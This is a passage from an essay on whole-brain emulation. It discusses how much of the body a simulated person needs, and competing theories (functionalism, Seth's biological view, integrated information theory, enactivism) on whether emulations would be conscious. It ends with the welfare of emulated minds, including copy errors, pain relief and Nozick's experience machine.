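How people interpret a signal may also matter. Savage, Felsenheimer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Making sense of sensation* that mental health depends partly on what people think caused a bodily sensation and what they think it means. An emulated woman who knew that a programmer had set her heart rate might dismiss a racing heart as a software fault, or find it more alarming for that reason, so simulating the heartbeat accurately would not guarantee the original feeling.

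### Hormones, hunger, illness and sleep

Slower signals should be easier to simulate. Sandberg said most hormones change over seconds to minutes and in relatively simple ways, so simulating them takes little computation compared with simulating the brain. Researchers can also map which neurons have receptors for them. He thought the harder problem was working out what makes the body produce more or less of each hormone. After a simulated meal, for example, the program would have to raise blood sugar and lower ghrelin, a hormone that drives hunger, by the right amounts.

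The brain responds to the level of a hormone wherever the hormone comes from. People whose thyroid gland produces too little hormone often become tired, low in mood and slow to think, and a daily tablet of the missing hormone usually corrects these symptoms. This suggests that an emulation needs the right hormone levels and the right rules for changing them, but can leave out most of the organ that makes the hormone.

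Some of these changes are unpleasant, and a designer might want to remove them. Smith (2025) points out in *The body sends a signal* that signals from the immune system can make people lethargic during a viral infection. An emulated person does not have to catch influenza. But Smith also notes that signals from the body influence emotions and decisions even when people are unaware of them. Removing a signal could therefore affect a person without their knowing why. Sandberg suspects that life might feel different if sugar and oxygen levels were always ideal.

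Removing sleep is riskier. Adenosine builds up while people are awake and makes them feel tired. A program could stop that buildup, but nobody knows whether a human brain model could keep learning for years without sleep. The daily clock also depends on changes in gene activity, as Sandberg and Bostrom observe, and a spiking network does not simulate those changes. They happen over minutes to hours, so a program could add a simplified clock and update it far less often than the neurons.

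A language-model agent's hunger can be just one more sentence in its prompt, whereas hunger hormones in a brain change how neurons respond to everything else, including things unrelated to food.

### Losing the senses or the ability to move

In the early 1950s, psychologists at McGill University paid 22 male students to lie in a small room with translucent goggles over their eyes and cuffs over their hands. Few stayed for more than two or three days. Many had trouble concentrating, and some hallucinated. People often cite these experiments as a reason to give an emulation a rich environment, but the students' expectations may explain part of the result. In 1964, Martin Orne and Karl Scheibe put volunteers in an ordinary room for four hours after showing them a "panic button" and asking them to sign a medical release form. The volunteers reported some of the same symptoms without any real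 sensory deprivation.

Cochlear implants show that the brain can work with very little input. An implant, which turns sound into electrical pulses in the inner ear, has at most about two dozen electrodes, while the auditory nerve has about 30,000 fibres. Many users can follow speech in a quiet room, usually after months of practice, but music and noisy places remain difficult. Adults who have been deaf from birth tend to benefit less, probably because their brains did not learn to process sound in childhood. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, the implant is adequate but not convincing. An emulated person would have an advantage because the program could reach every fibre.

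In locked-in syndrome, damage to the brainstem leaves a person conscious but almost completely paralysed. Many patients communicate only by moving their eyes. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* summarises a survey of 65 patients with the syndrome, in which 72 percent said they were happy and 82 percent were satisfied with their personal relationships. However, only 21 percent spent most of the day on activities they considered important, 58 percent did not want resuscitation if their heart stopped, and 7 percent wanted euthanasia.

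*Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome* (Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues, 2015) compared the answers 39 patients gave in 2007 and 2013. Nearly three-quarters reported a stable or improved quality of life, and how severe their disability was in 2007 did not predict their quality of life six years later. Relatives and carers tend to expect worse, according to *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* (Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama, 2023).

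The surveys probably make the condition look better than it is, because they include only people who could communicate and chose to answer. The follow-up also left out anyone who had died. The surveys are still good evidence that some people can value a life in which they can hardly move.

Locked-in patients are much weaker evidence about life without a body, because they mainly lose the ability to send commands to their muscles, and many still feel their bodies. The *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome* found that 49 percent of 51 patients reported pain that affected their quality of life, sleep and thinking. Most of those in pain had not told their clinical staff.

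### How the brain takes on a new body

An emulated person would have to accept a simulated body as their own, and some illusions suggest this might happen quickly. In the rubber hand illusion, which Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen described in 1998, a volunteer looks at a rubber hand while their real hand is hidden. An experimenter strokes both hands with brushes at the same time. Many volunteers begin to feel the touch on the rubber hand and to feel that it belongs to them.

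Bigna Lenggenhager, Olaf Blanke and colleagues extended the idea to the whole body in 2007. Volunteers wore a headset that showed their own back, filmed from two metres behind them, while an experimenter stroked it. The experimenter then moved them and asked them to return to where they had been standing. When the strokes they saw had matched the ones they felt, they tended to stop too close to where the virtual body had appeared.

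Suggestion may explain part of these results. In 2020 Peter Lush and colleagues found that people who respond strongly to suggestion report a stronger rubber hand illusion. The illusions are also brief, and volunteers know they can stop.

An emulated person should, however, find it easier in one respect to accept a new body. In the rubber-hand illusion, a volunteer's real hand keeps sending signals that conflict with the sight of the rubber one. An emulated brain would receive signals only from the simulated body, so it would avoid this conflict as long as the program kept sight, touch and muscle sense consistent.

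The evidence on artificial limbs is less encouraging. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026), a philosophical argument that consciousness depends on biology, cites evidence that people do not accept them easily. Between 90 and 98 percent of amputees feel a phantom limb, sometimes for decades. All the successful users interviewed said their artificial limb felt unnatural at first, and one compared it to "fitting a dead thing to your live body". The best results come when surgeons connect nerves to new muscle and skin, which the paper takes as a sign that living tissue is important.

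A simpler explanation for the surgical results is that an ordinary artificial limb sends almost no signals to the nerves that once served the real one, and the surgery gives engineers a way to reach those nerves. In an emulation, the program could send signals to them directly. Phantom limbs show that a brain can keep producing a sense of a body part that no longer exists, so a person who woke up in a simulated body of a different size or shape might feel phantom parts of the old one for years.

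### The nearest case to a brain without a body

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy with an operation called a hemispherotomy. They disconnect the diseased half of the cortex from the thalamus (a relay station deep in the brain), the brainstem and the other half of the cortex. The disconnected tissue stays in the skull and keeps its blood supply, but it receives almost no signals from the senses or the rest of the body.

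In *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025) studied ten children who had surgery to disconnect a whole hemisphere or a large part of one. They recorded electrical activity from the scalp while the children were awake, before the operation and at least six months after it. They then measured how steeply the strength of the signal falls from slow to fast rhythms, because the fall is steeper in deep sleep and under anaesthesia. After surgery, the isolated side showed large slow waves like those of deep sleep, which could persist for years, while activity on the connected side still resembled wakefulness. Colombo and colleagues take this as provisional evidence that the isolated cortex has little or no awareness.

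Brain scans provide less clear evidence. *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* (Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues, 2026) covers 26 people who had the operation, eight of whom had enough intact tissue for the isolated side to be analysed. In those eight, regions that are normally active together when people daydream or remember were still active together. Bauer and colleagues consider this activity necessary for consciousness but not proof of it. Colombo and colleagues point out that similar patterns can persist in coma and under anaesthesia.

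The isolated cortex has lost the brainstem and thalamus, which keep the cortex awake, as well as the body, and most of these patients' tissue was already damaged. The result therefore doesn't show that a brain falls asleep without a body. It is a better argument for including the brainstem and thalamus in an emulation than for simulating a body, because an emulation of the cortex alone might never wake up.

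Even in the closest human cases, every person who could describe their experience had a living brainstem, a blood supply and most of their internal signals. Waterman had a heartbeat and hormones, spinal patients had a vagus nerve, and the volunteers at McGill could feel their own breathing. These cases can't show what it would be like to lose all of that at once.

### How much of the original body does an emulation need?

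Zanichelli and colleagues describe two positions. According to the first, a faithful emulation must reproduce the original body in considerable detail. A person's skills fit their limb length, weight distribution and muscle properties, and part of the learning happens in the spinal cord. Hormones and metabolism also influence temperament and drives, so a generic body might change what the person is like.

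The second position, which Zanichelli and colleagues base on McKenzie's 2022 work, is that a working loop between brain and world is enough. Lasting memories and personality are in the brain, while the body mostly causes passing states such as moods. People can lose limbs, organs, eyes or ears and keep their memories. The brain also represents the senses and the body in orderly maps, which would give engineers a place to connect a substitute. The brain can then adapt to the new signals.

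The second position is more convincing about the body's mechanics. A tennis player in an unfamiliar body would probably play badly at first, but Waterman's recovery and ordinary growth show that people can relearn how to move. A copy of the original body would save the emulated person months or years of practice. The copy does not seem necessary to preserve anything else, although a body that ignored physics could be hard to use. Sandberg thinks a virtual body with no momentum would probably move too quickly to control.

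The first position has a stronger case on chemistry. Moods pass partly because the body keeps returning its hormones to a particular level, which differs between people. If a simulation set that level wrong, the effect on mood would last. Someone with an untreated thyroid deficiency can be tired and low for years without losing any memories. But doctors could measure a person's usual hormone levels before the scan, and the program could reproduce them without copying every organ.

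The argument from replacement also has a gap. Even if someone can manage without any one part of the body, it doesn't follow that they can manage without all of them together. A person can lose either kidney and stay healthy, for example, but needs treatment to survive losing both.

In *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) propose judging an emulation by how well it matches the original person across a wide range of skills. They expect some biological processes to have effects that are very hard to detect in behaviour, and think other processes, such as a limited supply of oxygen in the blood, might be undesirable. Developers could use such tests to see what changes when they remove one part of the simulated body at a time. Sandberg warns that behaving correctly is not enough if the emulation should also feel right. Developers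 would have to ask the person, who might not remember clearly what the original felt like.

On present evidence, an emulated person can move and act normally only with muscle sense, touch, a model of the spinal cord, and sensory signals that respond promptly to movement. The program also has to keep the brain's chemistry, including the hormones that affect mood and alertness, within a normal range. The person probably needs a pulse and breathing that respond to events for emotions to feel as they did before emulation, but may be able to have emotions without them.

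Much of the rest of the body looks optional. Sandberg would leave out the spleen, most of the mechanics of the intestine and the growth of fingernails. The exact shape of the original body, illness and feedback from facial muscles could probably be omitted too, at least for someone who did not mind the difference.

There is too little evidence to decide whether a simulated body must include gut microbes, background immune signals and a need for sleep. The largest untested change is removing all signals from inside the body for months or years. Until someone tests that on simpler emulations, the cautious choice is to include a rough version of every bodily feedback loop, since most need far less computation than the brain.

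## Would a simulated person have experiences?

A good simulated body could help an emulated person act normally, but it would not show that she feels anything. Philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about what makes a brain conscious. A detailed enough emulation would have experiences much like the original person's if consciousness depends on how a system's states cause one another. But if it depends on living tissue, or on how the machine's circuits physically connect, the same emulation could describe feelings without having any.

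"Consciousness" here means having experiences at all, such as tasting coffee or feeling a headache. Philosophers call the felt qualities of experience *qualia*.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

*Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995) gives the best-known argument that a silicon brain would be conscious. It defends a form of functionalism in which two systems with the same fine-grained organization have the same kind of experiences. A system's organization consists of its components, the states each can be in, and the rules by which each component's next state depends on the others and on outside input. What the components are made of doesn't matter. The description has to be detailed enough to determine how the system would behave in any situation, and Chalmers thinks a description at the level of neurons is probably sufficient.

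He begins by assuming the opposite of what he wants to prove:

1. Suppose a silicon copy of a woman's brain has the same organization as the original but no experiences.
2. Surgeons replace one of her neurons with a chip that responds to every input as the neuron did. They replace a second neuron, then a third, until her whole brain is silicon. Her behaviour never changes.
3. By assumption, she starts with rich experiences and ends with none, so they must either vanish suddenly or fade.
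4. If they vanish suddenly, replacing a single neuron, or even a few molecules in it, can switch off a whole field of experience. Chalmers finds this very implausible, since no known fundamental law of nature contains such jumps.
5. If they fade, she has only faint experiences when the surgeons are halfway through. She sees a bright red shirt as a dull pink and barely feels her headache. But she still describes the shirt as bright red and complains that her head is throbbing, and she believes what she says, because her brain's organization is unchanged.
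6. She is then rational and attentive but wrong about almost everything she feels. Chalmers thinks it far more likely that her experiences never faded, in which case the silicon copy is conscious too.

In a second version of the argument, the silicon brain sees blue where the woman sees red. The series must then include two brains that differ in at most a tenth of their parts but have noticeably different experiences. Surgeons could install the silicon version of that tenth beside her own neurons, with a switch between them. Each time they flipped it, the apple in front of her would appear to her to change colour, but she would notice nothing. Chalmers adds that if such changes were possible, they might already be happening to everyone, because the molecules in a brain keep changing while its neurons function the same way.

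### Where critics stop the argument

John Searle, a philosopher who rejected functionalism, objected to the fifth step. He imagined a patient who wants to shout that he is going blind but hears his own voice calmly report a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's brain could produce this horror, because the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done without the chips, and Searle did not think that the chips were producing the new thoughts.

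Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, questions whether we should expect the woman with the switch to notice a change. If both circuits send exactly the same signals to the front of the brain, it would not be absurd for her to miss a real difference in experience when she introspects. Critics can also question the half-replaced woman's reports, since someone who doubts what a fully silicon person says about her feelings has little reason to believe a person who is half silicon.

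These objections show that the argument isn't a proof, and Chalmers does not present it as one. It still strengthens the case that the silicon brain is conscious, because a critic who denies this has to accept that a person who reasons normally could be massively mistaken about her own experience. That would be strange in an ordinary person, but it is harder to judge in someone whose neurons have been replaced with chips, because nobody has observed such a person.

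One could also doubt that the copy could exist. Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers's principle could be true even if the laws of nature allowed only neurons and similar cells to have the necessary organization, in which case no silicon brain would ever be conscious.

### From chips to a program

The surgeons' chips are separate objects that act on each other directly. In an ordinary computer, an emulated neuron is a set of numbers in memory, which a processor reads, updates and writes back before moving on to the next neuron.

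Chalmers deals with this difference by extending the replacement. In his thought experiment, tiny people take over the neurons' jobs one at a time. Each person then takes on more neurons, keeping a written record of each one's state, until a single clerk does every job with an enormous pile of notes. Chalmers argues that if the notes preserve the original causal organization, the system still has experiences, though the clerk does not share them. A processor with its memory is much like the clerk with the notes. This seems the weakest part of the argument for brain emulation, because a critic can say that the clerk now causes all the changes, whereas the neurons caused changes in one another.

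The argument also applies only to emulations that preserve the brain's organization. A model that cannot learn does not preserve it, and a population model or a small neural network trained to imitate an emulation probably doesn't either.

Speed is a smaller gap, because surgeons could not put a circuit that runs a thousand times too fast into a living brain and expect it to work. Chalmers answers that they could test a slowed-down version of the circuit. The only remaining objection would be that speed alone changes experience, and he sees little reason to believe that it does.

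### Does simulated rain make anything wet?

In 1980 Searle pointed out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet, and asked why a simulated mind should be any more real. He accepted that a machine could think, since he considered the brain a machine. But he thought consciousness came from the brain's particular causal powers, and that running a program was not enough to reproduce them.

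Searle argued that simulating a mind doesn't produce one, just as simulating a rainstorm doesn't make anything wet. A common reply, which appears in the discussion of *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* on the forum LessWrong, is that a simulated calculator really adds numbers. Searle's comparison works only if consciousness is like wetness rather than addition, and the comparison can't show that it is.

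*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) distinguishes two ways in which a computer can relate to a brain. The computer may count as a simulation only because an observer decides that certain numbers stand for voltages. Or it may also *realize* the brain's organization, which requires states that affect how the machine behaves when someone disturbs it. An emulation might meet this requirement, but a film of brain activity does not, because changing one frame does not alter the next.

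Kanai and Ma prove that if consciousness depends only on this kind of organization, any system with that organization has the same conscious properties. They acknowledge that the result follows almost immediately from their definitions. It is useful because it puts the burden on critics to identify what a simulation lacks.

### Seth's case for living bodies

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth challenges the assumption that computation is enough for consciousness and argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. On this view, experience is closely tied to the way a body keeps itself alive, for example by controlling its temperature and energy supply. Alex O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious* mentions one of Seth's reasons for doubting that a model of neural signals could be complete. Some neurons interact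 with the body's metabolism, so a full simulation of the brain would have to simulate metabolism too.

A programmer could try to answer Seth by adding code that tracks an emulated woman's blood sugar, makes her hungry when it falls and lets her die if it reaches zero. But the computer would keep running whatever her blood sugar was, because its electricity comes from outside and a technician replaces its broken parts. In a living cell, the chemical reactions that control the cell's condition also rebuild the cell.

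Simulating metabolism therefore probably would not satisfy Seth, since it only adds more computation. The title of his response to commentators, listed on his *Key publications* page as *The Stuff Matters*, suggests the same. He does not rule out artificial consciousness, which he thinks becomes more plausible as machines become more brain-like or life-like, and *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, a critical essay, describes him as open to systems that are "in some relevant sense alive". On this view, a machine that had to find its own energy and rebuild its own parts would be a better candidate than a data centre that simulated metabolism in more detail.

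It is hard to say which feature of life matters. Kleiner argues in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems. If the feature that matters is feedback that keeps a quantity within limits, a thermostat has a simple form of it and a program can have a complicated one. If it is real chemistry, Seth's supporters need to explain what the chemistry contributes beyond its pattern of causes and effects. Everything known to be conscious is alive, but it also has a brain made of neurons, so we can't tell from the correlation alone which is the cause.

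Seth's view provides a good response to the replacement argument. If part of a neuron's function is to respond to the body's metabolism, a chip that copies only its electrical signals does not fully replace it, and a chip that did might have to be almost a living cell.

### Why the wiring of the computer might matter

Integrated information theory (IIT), developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, gives a different reason to doubt that an emulation would be conscious. Tononi started from properties that every experience is supposed to have, including being a single whole, and looked for physical systems with matching properties.

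Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025) outline the calculation in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*. The first step is to work out how strongly the system's present state constrains its own past and future states. The second is to divide the system where the division loses the least, and measure the loss, which is called φs. If nothing is lost, the system is really two systems. Among overlapping groups of parts, only the group with the highest φs counts as a *complex*, and only a complex can have experiences. Another quantity, Φ, adds up the causal structure within the complex and measures how much consciousness it has.

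Systems that behave the same way can have different values of Φ. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) compares three devices that could open a tollbooth gate after eight coins. Each has three on/off units, enough for 2³ = 8 states. All three go through the same sequence of overall states, but their units are wired differently. Two have the same φs, but one of those two has fewer causal relations among its parts and therefore a lower Φ.

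Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, apply the same reasoning to a computer:

1. They take a small system of on/off units.
2. They use similar units to build a basic computer that stores its program in memory.
3. They have the computer simulate the small system with full functional equivalence.
4. They analyse the causes and effects among the computer's own physical units, not the simulated ones.

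The computer's causal structure differs fundamentally from that of the system it simulates, even though the two do the same thing. This is true whichever system the computer simulates, because a new program changes what is in memory but not the connections between the circuits. Findlay and colleagues conclude that a computer might simulate every neuron in a person's brain without reproducing her experience.

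In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and Christof Koch noted that each element in a digital circuit connects to only a few others. They suspected that a full-sized computer would therefore break up into many tiny complexes with very low Φ, each changing at the speed of the computer's clock. IIT thus leaves open that the machine has some experience, but implies that it would belong to small pieces of circuitry rather than to the emulated person.

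IIT does not require living tissue, so different hardware could change the verdict. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a silicon brain that met the theory's requirements and had a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's would be conscious in the same sense as a human. Such a machine would probably need a physical circuit for each neuron, wired directly to the circuits for the neurons it signals. *Neuromorphic* chips, which imitate neurons in electronics, are a step in this direction. But a chip that saves space by using one circuit for hundreds of neurons in turn would still work like Chalmers's clerk.

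### How strong is IIT's verdict?

The worked example is tiny compared with a real computer, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical for larger systems. Even 302 units, the number of neurons in the worm *C. elegans*, form about 8 × 10⁹⁰ groups that might be complexes. The conclusion about a data centre is therefore an extrapolation. Marshall and colleagues reject the idea that computers could be conscious because of the functions they perform, but say that further study is needed on whether their physical causal structure could make them conscious.

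The replacement argument is a bigger problem for IIT. *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (2018) argues that IIT implies the cases Chalmers finds absurd are possible, because it allows two systems to function identically and differ in experience. A person's experience could then fade without her being able to notice. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) describes a reply from IIT's defenders, that healthy adults can check their reports against their own experience, while the replaced system would have no such check. This reply protects IIT from the argument, but it means that the replaced person's reports can't be used as evidence about her experience.

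Kanai and Ma also question why the analysis should start with the computer's hardware elements, since combinations of them might better describe the machine's own organization. IIT allows larger units made of several smaller ones, but Marshall and colleagues explain that each larger unit must have integrated causal power of its own. An emulated neuron whose numbers sit in memory until a shared processor updates them would probably fail that requirement. IIT also counts only one level of detail. Without that rule, an emulation could have experiences at the level of its simulated neurons regardless of what happened in the chips.

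### Would a brain in a vat need a body?

Philosophers often imagine a brain in a vat, kept alive by machines and fed false signals, whose experiences match those of an ordinary person. Thompson and Cosmelli (2011) argue in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?* that to keep the brain alive and working normally, the vat would have to supply oxygen and nutrients, remove waste, adjust both as the brain's activity changed, and send back signals that fitted the brain's commands. They conclude that a vat able to do all this would be a substitute body, so the brain would belong to an embodied agent in a world.

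Their *enactive* view treats consciousness as part of how a living body regulates itself while interacting with its surroundings. An obvious objection is that experience could depend on a body without the body being part of it, as a lamp depends on a power station. Thompson (2018), in *Evolving Enactivism*, distinguishes a body that causally influences thinking from one that is a proper part of it. The vat argument makes a strong case for causal influence, but the claim that the body is part of thinking needs further support. The known effects of body signals on emotion, described in the previous section, could also be purely causal.

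An emulated brain needs no oxygen, so a simulated body has less to do than a vat that keeps a biological brain alive. A simulated body seems a good substitute for a real one if it exchanges the same kinds of signals with the brain and the simulated world. But Thompson and Cosmelli describe a *living* body as one of the biological requirements for consciousness. Read literally, this requirement rules out a simulated body for much the same reason as Seth's view does. A looser version of the enactive view could accept one.

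### What each view implies

The table applies the four views to the main kinds of simulated person. Some entries are inferences, because few of these writers discuss all four cases. The first two cases and the language-model agent run on conventional computers.

| View | Emulation without a body | Emulation with a convincing body | The same, on brain-like hardware | Language-model agent | Decisive design choice |
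|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functionalism | Probably conscious, but perhaps in an abnormal state | Conscious, much like the original | No difference | Open | How faithfully the model preserves the brain's organization |
| Seth's biological view | Unlikely | Unlikely | More plausible, but still not alive | Unlikely | Whether the system is alive |
| Integrated information theory | Almost no experience | Almost no experience | Possibly as conscious as a living brain | Almost no experience | How the circuits physically connect |
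| Enactive view | Not conscious | Conscious only if a simulated body counts | Same as on a conventional computer | Not conscious | A body that regulates itself in a world |

For a functionalist, extra computation should go into the brain model. If ion channels or chemical signals turn out to be part of the relevant organization, the model might need 10²² FLOP/s or more instead of 10¹⁸, but any computer fast enough could run it. Under IIT, the choice of hardware is decisive. Doubling the detail on a conventional machine would make no difference, and neither would a better body, since IIT counts only causes and effects within the system. On the looser enactive view, the decisive addition is a convincing body with senses, which takes less than a thousandth of the computation of a spiking brain. Seth's view does not tie consciousness to any number of FLOP/s.

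The replacement argument does not apply to language-model agents, because they don't copy anyone's brain. Functionalists can therefore disagree about these agents, since they have to decide which more general kind of organization is enough for consciousness. *Consciousness and AI*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, notes that conventional computers could apparently implement some of the proposed features, such as mechanisms that select information and distribute it widely. According to *AI and Consciousness*, Chalmers argued in 2023 for about 25 percent confidence in conscious AI within a decade, while the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2025 that AI systems were already conscious.

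Even if a language model had experiences, they might have little to do with the character it was playing. When an agent's prompt describes a headache, the model predicts what a person with a headache would say. A functionalist would still need evidence that something in the model has the same role as pain in a brain.

### Why behaviour cannot settle it

Two machines can behave identically but work differently. In an example from Kanai and Ma, a machine has two memory cells, x and y, each containing 0 or 1, and receives an input u at every step. The new x is the old y. The new y is 1 if exactly one of the old x and u is 1, and otherwise 0. The machine's output is x. If both cells start at 0 and a single 1 arrives, followed by zeros, the output is 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and keeps alternating.

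Another machine could give the same outputs by looking them up in a table of every possible series of inputs. For 20 steps, the table would need 2²⁰ complete series, or about a million. Nobody could distinguish the two machines by their outputs alone. But only the first machine contains y, and if someone set y to 0 after one step, the alternation would never start.

Looking inside the two machines helps only if people agree on what to look for. Kanai and Ma would compare how the machines respond when someone changes their internal parts. IIT's supporters would also calculate how the physical units combine into complexes, and Seth would ask whether either machine was alive.

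Asking an emulated woman whether she feels pain has the same weakness. If the emulation is accurate, she will say yes, because the original would have. Suppose an observer gives her a 50 percent chance of being conscious, and thinks there is a 99 percent chance that she will say yes whether she is or not. After she answers, the probability that she is conscious is:

(0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 50 percent

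Her answer would be useful evidence only if an unconscious emulation were less likely to give it. Chalmers says much the same about his own experiment. If surgeons really installed the switch, he would report that nothing had changed, but he accepts that his report would not prove it.

Behaviour can still show that an emulation is inaccurate. If the emulated woman no longer pulls her hand away from a hot stove, something in her brain's organization has probably changed, and a functionalist should be less confident that her experiences match the original's. Even fluent talk about pain from a language-model agent is weak evidence that it feels pain, because the model learned to talk that way from millions of descriptions by people who had felt it.

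## What would make simulated lives go well or badly?

If simulated people can have experiences, their welfare will depend on how accurately developers copied their brains, what kind of world they live in, and how the computers' operators treat them. They could be free of disease and ageing. But one mistake could hurt thousands of them at once, and they might have no way to leave or complain.

### Harms from a poor copy

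Even if a scan recorded 99.9% of a brain's 10¹⁴ synapses correctly, 100 billion would be wrong. Random errors might do little harm, since living brains gain and lose synapses all the time. Systematic errors are more dangerous. If the software that classifies synapses regularly mistook one type of inhibitory synapse for an excitatory one, an emulated person might have seizures or constant fear. Developers would probably process every scan with the same software, so everyone in the simulated world could have the same fault.

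Missing senses can cause unpleasant experiences. Many people who lose their hearing develop tinnitus, a ringing with no outside source. Some people who lose their sight begin to see patterns or figures that aren't there. An emulated brain that received too little sensory input might produce similar effects.

Pain can also arise in a part of the body that isn't injured. After a stroke that damages the brain's pathways for sensation, some patients feel a constant burning in a healthy arm or leg. A wiring error in those pathways could cause the same pain in an emulated person, even though the program's records would show a healthy body. Sandberg and Bostrom thought a simulated body could leave out pain from inflammation, but this would not help someone whose pain began in the brain.

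She might also be unable to tell anyone. If the fault affected her motor signals too, she would be worse off than most locked-in patients, who can at least move their eyes. In a warning quoted by Gizmodo, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger compared early artificial minds to infants with severe cognitive disabilities. He thought these minds would experience their own deficits and have nobody to represent them on an ethics committee. Sandberg has a similar worry about the failures that might come before a working emulation. "We don't want to climb to the heavens on a pile of corpses," he said, according to Inverse.

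Even a faithful copy of a person could have a bad life in a poor simulated world. Permanent residents would probably find a merely adequate world confining, as Sandberg and Bostrom expected. An operator with the resources to simulate brains at the level of spiking neurons would have little excuse for giving them only a bare room. Even beautiful surroundings may feel confining if residents can never go anywhere new or talk to anyone outside.

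### Treating an emulation like its original

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposed a principle of analogy for judging how people treat virtual animals. He told Gizmodo that it might be best to assume an emulation could have the same mental processes as its original. Under that assumption, an emulated mouse would get the protection a living mouse deserves, and an emulated person would have the moral standing of a human being.

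The main reason for this rule is that protecting an emulated mouse that feels nothing wastes some time and money, whereas ignoring one that can suffer may mean torturing it thousands of times. Sandberg adds in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that pinching an emulated mouse's tail shows the same cruelty as pinching a living one's. This reason concerns the character of the person who pinches, so it applies even if the emulated mouse has no experiences.

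The rule is harder to apply to models that copy only part of a brain. For example, it is unclear whether the Digital Brain, with its randomly drawn connections, has an "original" in the relevant sense. Language-model agents don't copy a brain at all, so the rule gives little guidance about them. A damaged emulation could also suffer more than the healthy person it came from, so the original is not a safe upper limit on suffering.

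Sandberg also recommends giving emulations pain relief. *The Interests of Digital Minds* suggests borrowing from the "three Rs" of animal research: replace animals where possible, reduce the number used, and refine experiments to cause less suffering, for example with painkillers and suitable housing.

Pain relief could be more precise in an emulation than in a living patient, because developers can change the activity of any neuron. But ordinary drugs might not work. Morphine, for example, acts on opioid receptors, which a simple spiking network does not include. Developers would then have to quiet the neurons directly, which could also affect attention and emotion, because many of the neurons involved in pain take part in those too. Practising on emulations of small animals would be safer.

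Reduction, the principle of using fewer animals, also doesn't necessarily mean fewer painful experiences. Researchers could scan one mouse and run a hundred experiments on its emulation, returning it to the same saved state each time. If each experiment was painful, there would still be a hundred painful experiences.

### Is a good virtual life worse than a physical one?

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, list sensory pleasure, love, knowledge, social connection and achievement among the things people want from life. They think virtual reality could easily provide close equivalents of all of these. The best-known argument that something would still be missing comes from Robert Nozick's 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*.

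Nozick imagined an experience machine that could make someone believe they were writing a great novel or making a friend while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain. He thought we would have good reasons to refuse it. People want to do certain things, not just feel as if they are doing them. They want to be a certain kind of person, and someone floating in a tank is neither brave nor kind. They also want contact with a reality deeper than anything humans have made. If these reasons are good, how well a life goes depends on more than how it feels.

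The philosopher Felipe De Brigard suspected that people refuse partly because they prefer the life they already have. In a 2010 study, he reversed the scenario by asking participants to imagine learning that they were already in a machine and could leave. When they read that their real life was in a maximum-security prison, almost nine in ten chose to stay. About half stayed when the real life was that of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, and slightly under half stayed when they were given no information about it.

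If people valued contact with reality above everything else, most should have left in all three versions. But about half gave up a familiar life for a real one they knew nothing about, so the results don't show that reality is worthless to people either.

In a 2014 study, Dan Weijers tried to remove the effect of people's preference for a familiar life. More than four-fifths of his participants rejected Nozick's original machine. He also asked about a stranger who had unknowingly spent about half his time in a machine and now had to choose permanently between the machine and reality. Slightly more than half thought the stranger should choose the machine. This suggests that much of the resistance to Nozick's machine has little to do with the value of reality, although people may care less about reality when the life is someone else's.

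These studies show what people prefer, which may differ from what is good for them. They also apply to some simulated people better than others. Someone deciding whether to have her brain scanned faces a choice like the one Nozick described. An emulated person who already lives in a virtual world is more like De Brigard's participants, except that she may have no living body to return to.

A shared world avoids part of Nozick's objection. The friend in his machine is only an experience that the machine produces, but an emulated friend can refuse a request, keep a secret or feel hurt by a lie. A resident who risks her own safety to help such a friend has really done something for someone and shown real courage. She still lacks the contact with a deeper reality that Nozick wanted, because people made her whole world. If her friends are secretly language-model agents that feel nothing, the rest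 of his objection applies too, because she would be wrong about who loved her even if she never found out.

David Chalmers argues in his 2022 book *Reality+* that virtual worlds are real. In his view, a virtual object is a digital object, a pattern of bits in a computer. It exists, it affects other things, and it doesn't depend on anyone believing in it. Chalmers also thinks people can live fully meaningful lives in virtual worlds. Unlike people in the experience machine, they make their own choices and can deal with other people.

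This is a good answer to the charge that everything in a virtual world is an illusion, but such a world could still lack things of value, because something can be real and still be a poor substitute. A virtual forest could be a real digital object and contain no living animals, which would matter to someone who loved wildlife. A person's achievements also need to last. If the operator resets the town every night, a gardener loses her flowers whether or not they were real digital objects.

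Simulated people could also have pleasures that physical people lack. Shulman and Bostrom argue that evolution probably made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal matters as much. Engineers might change this balance in a digital mind. Shulman and Bostrom warn that radical changes to an emulation of a particular person could destroy what she values about herself. It seems safer to begin with small changes that she can ask to undo.

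### Does a faster life count for more?

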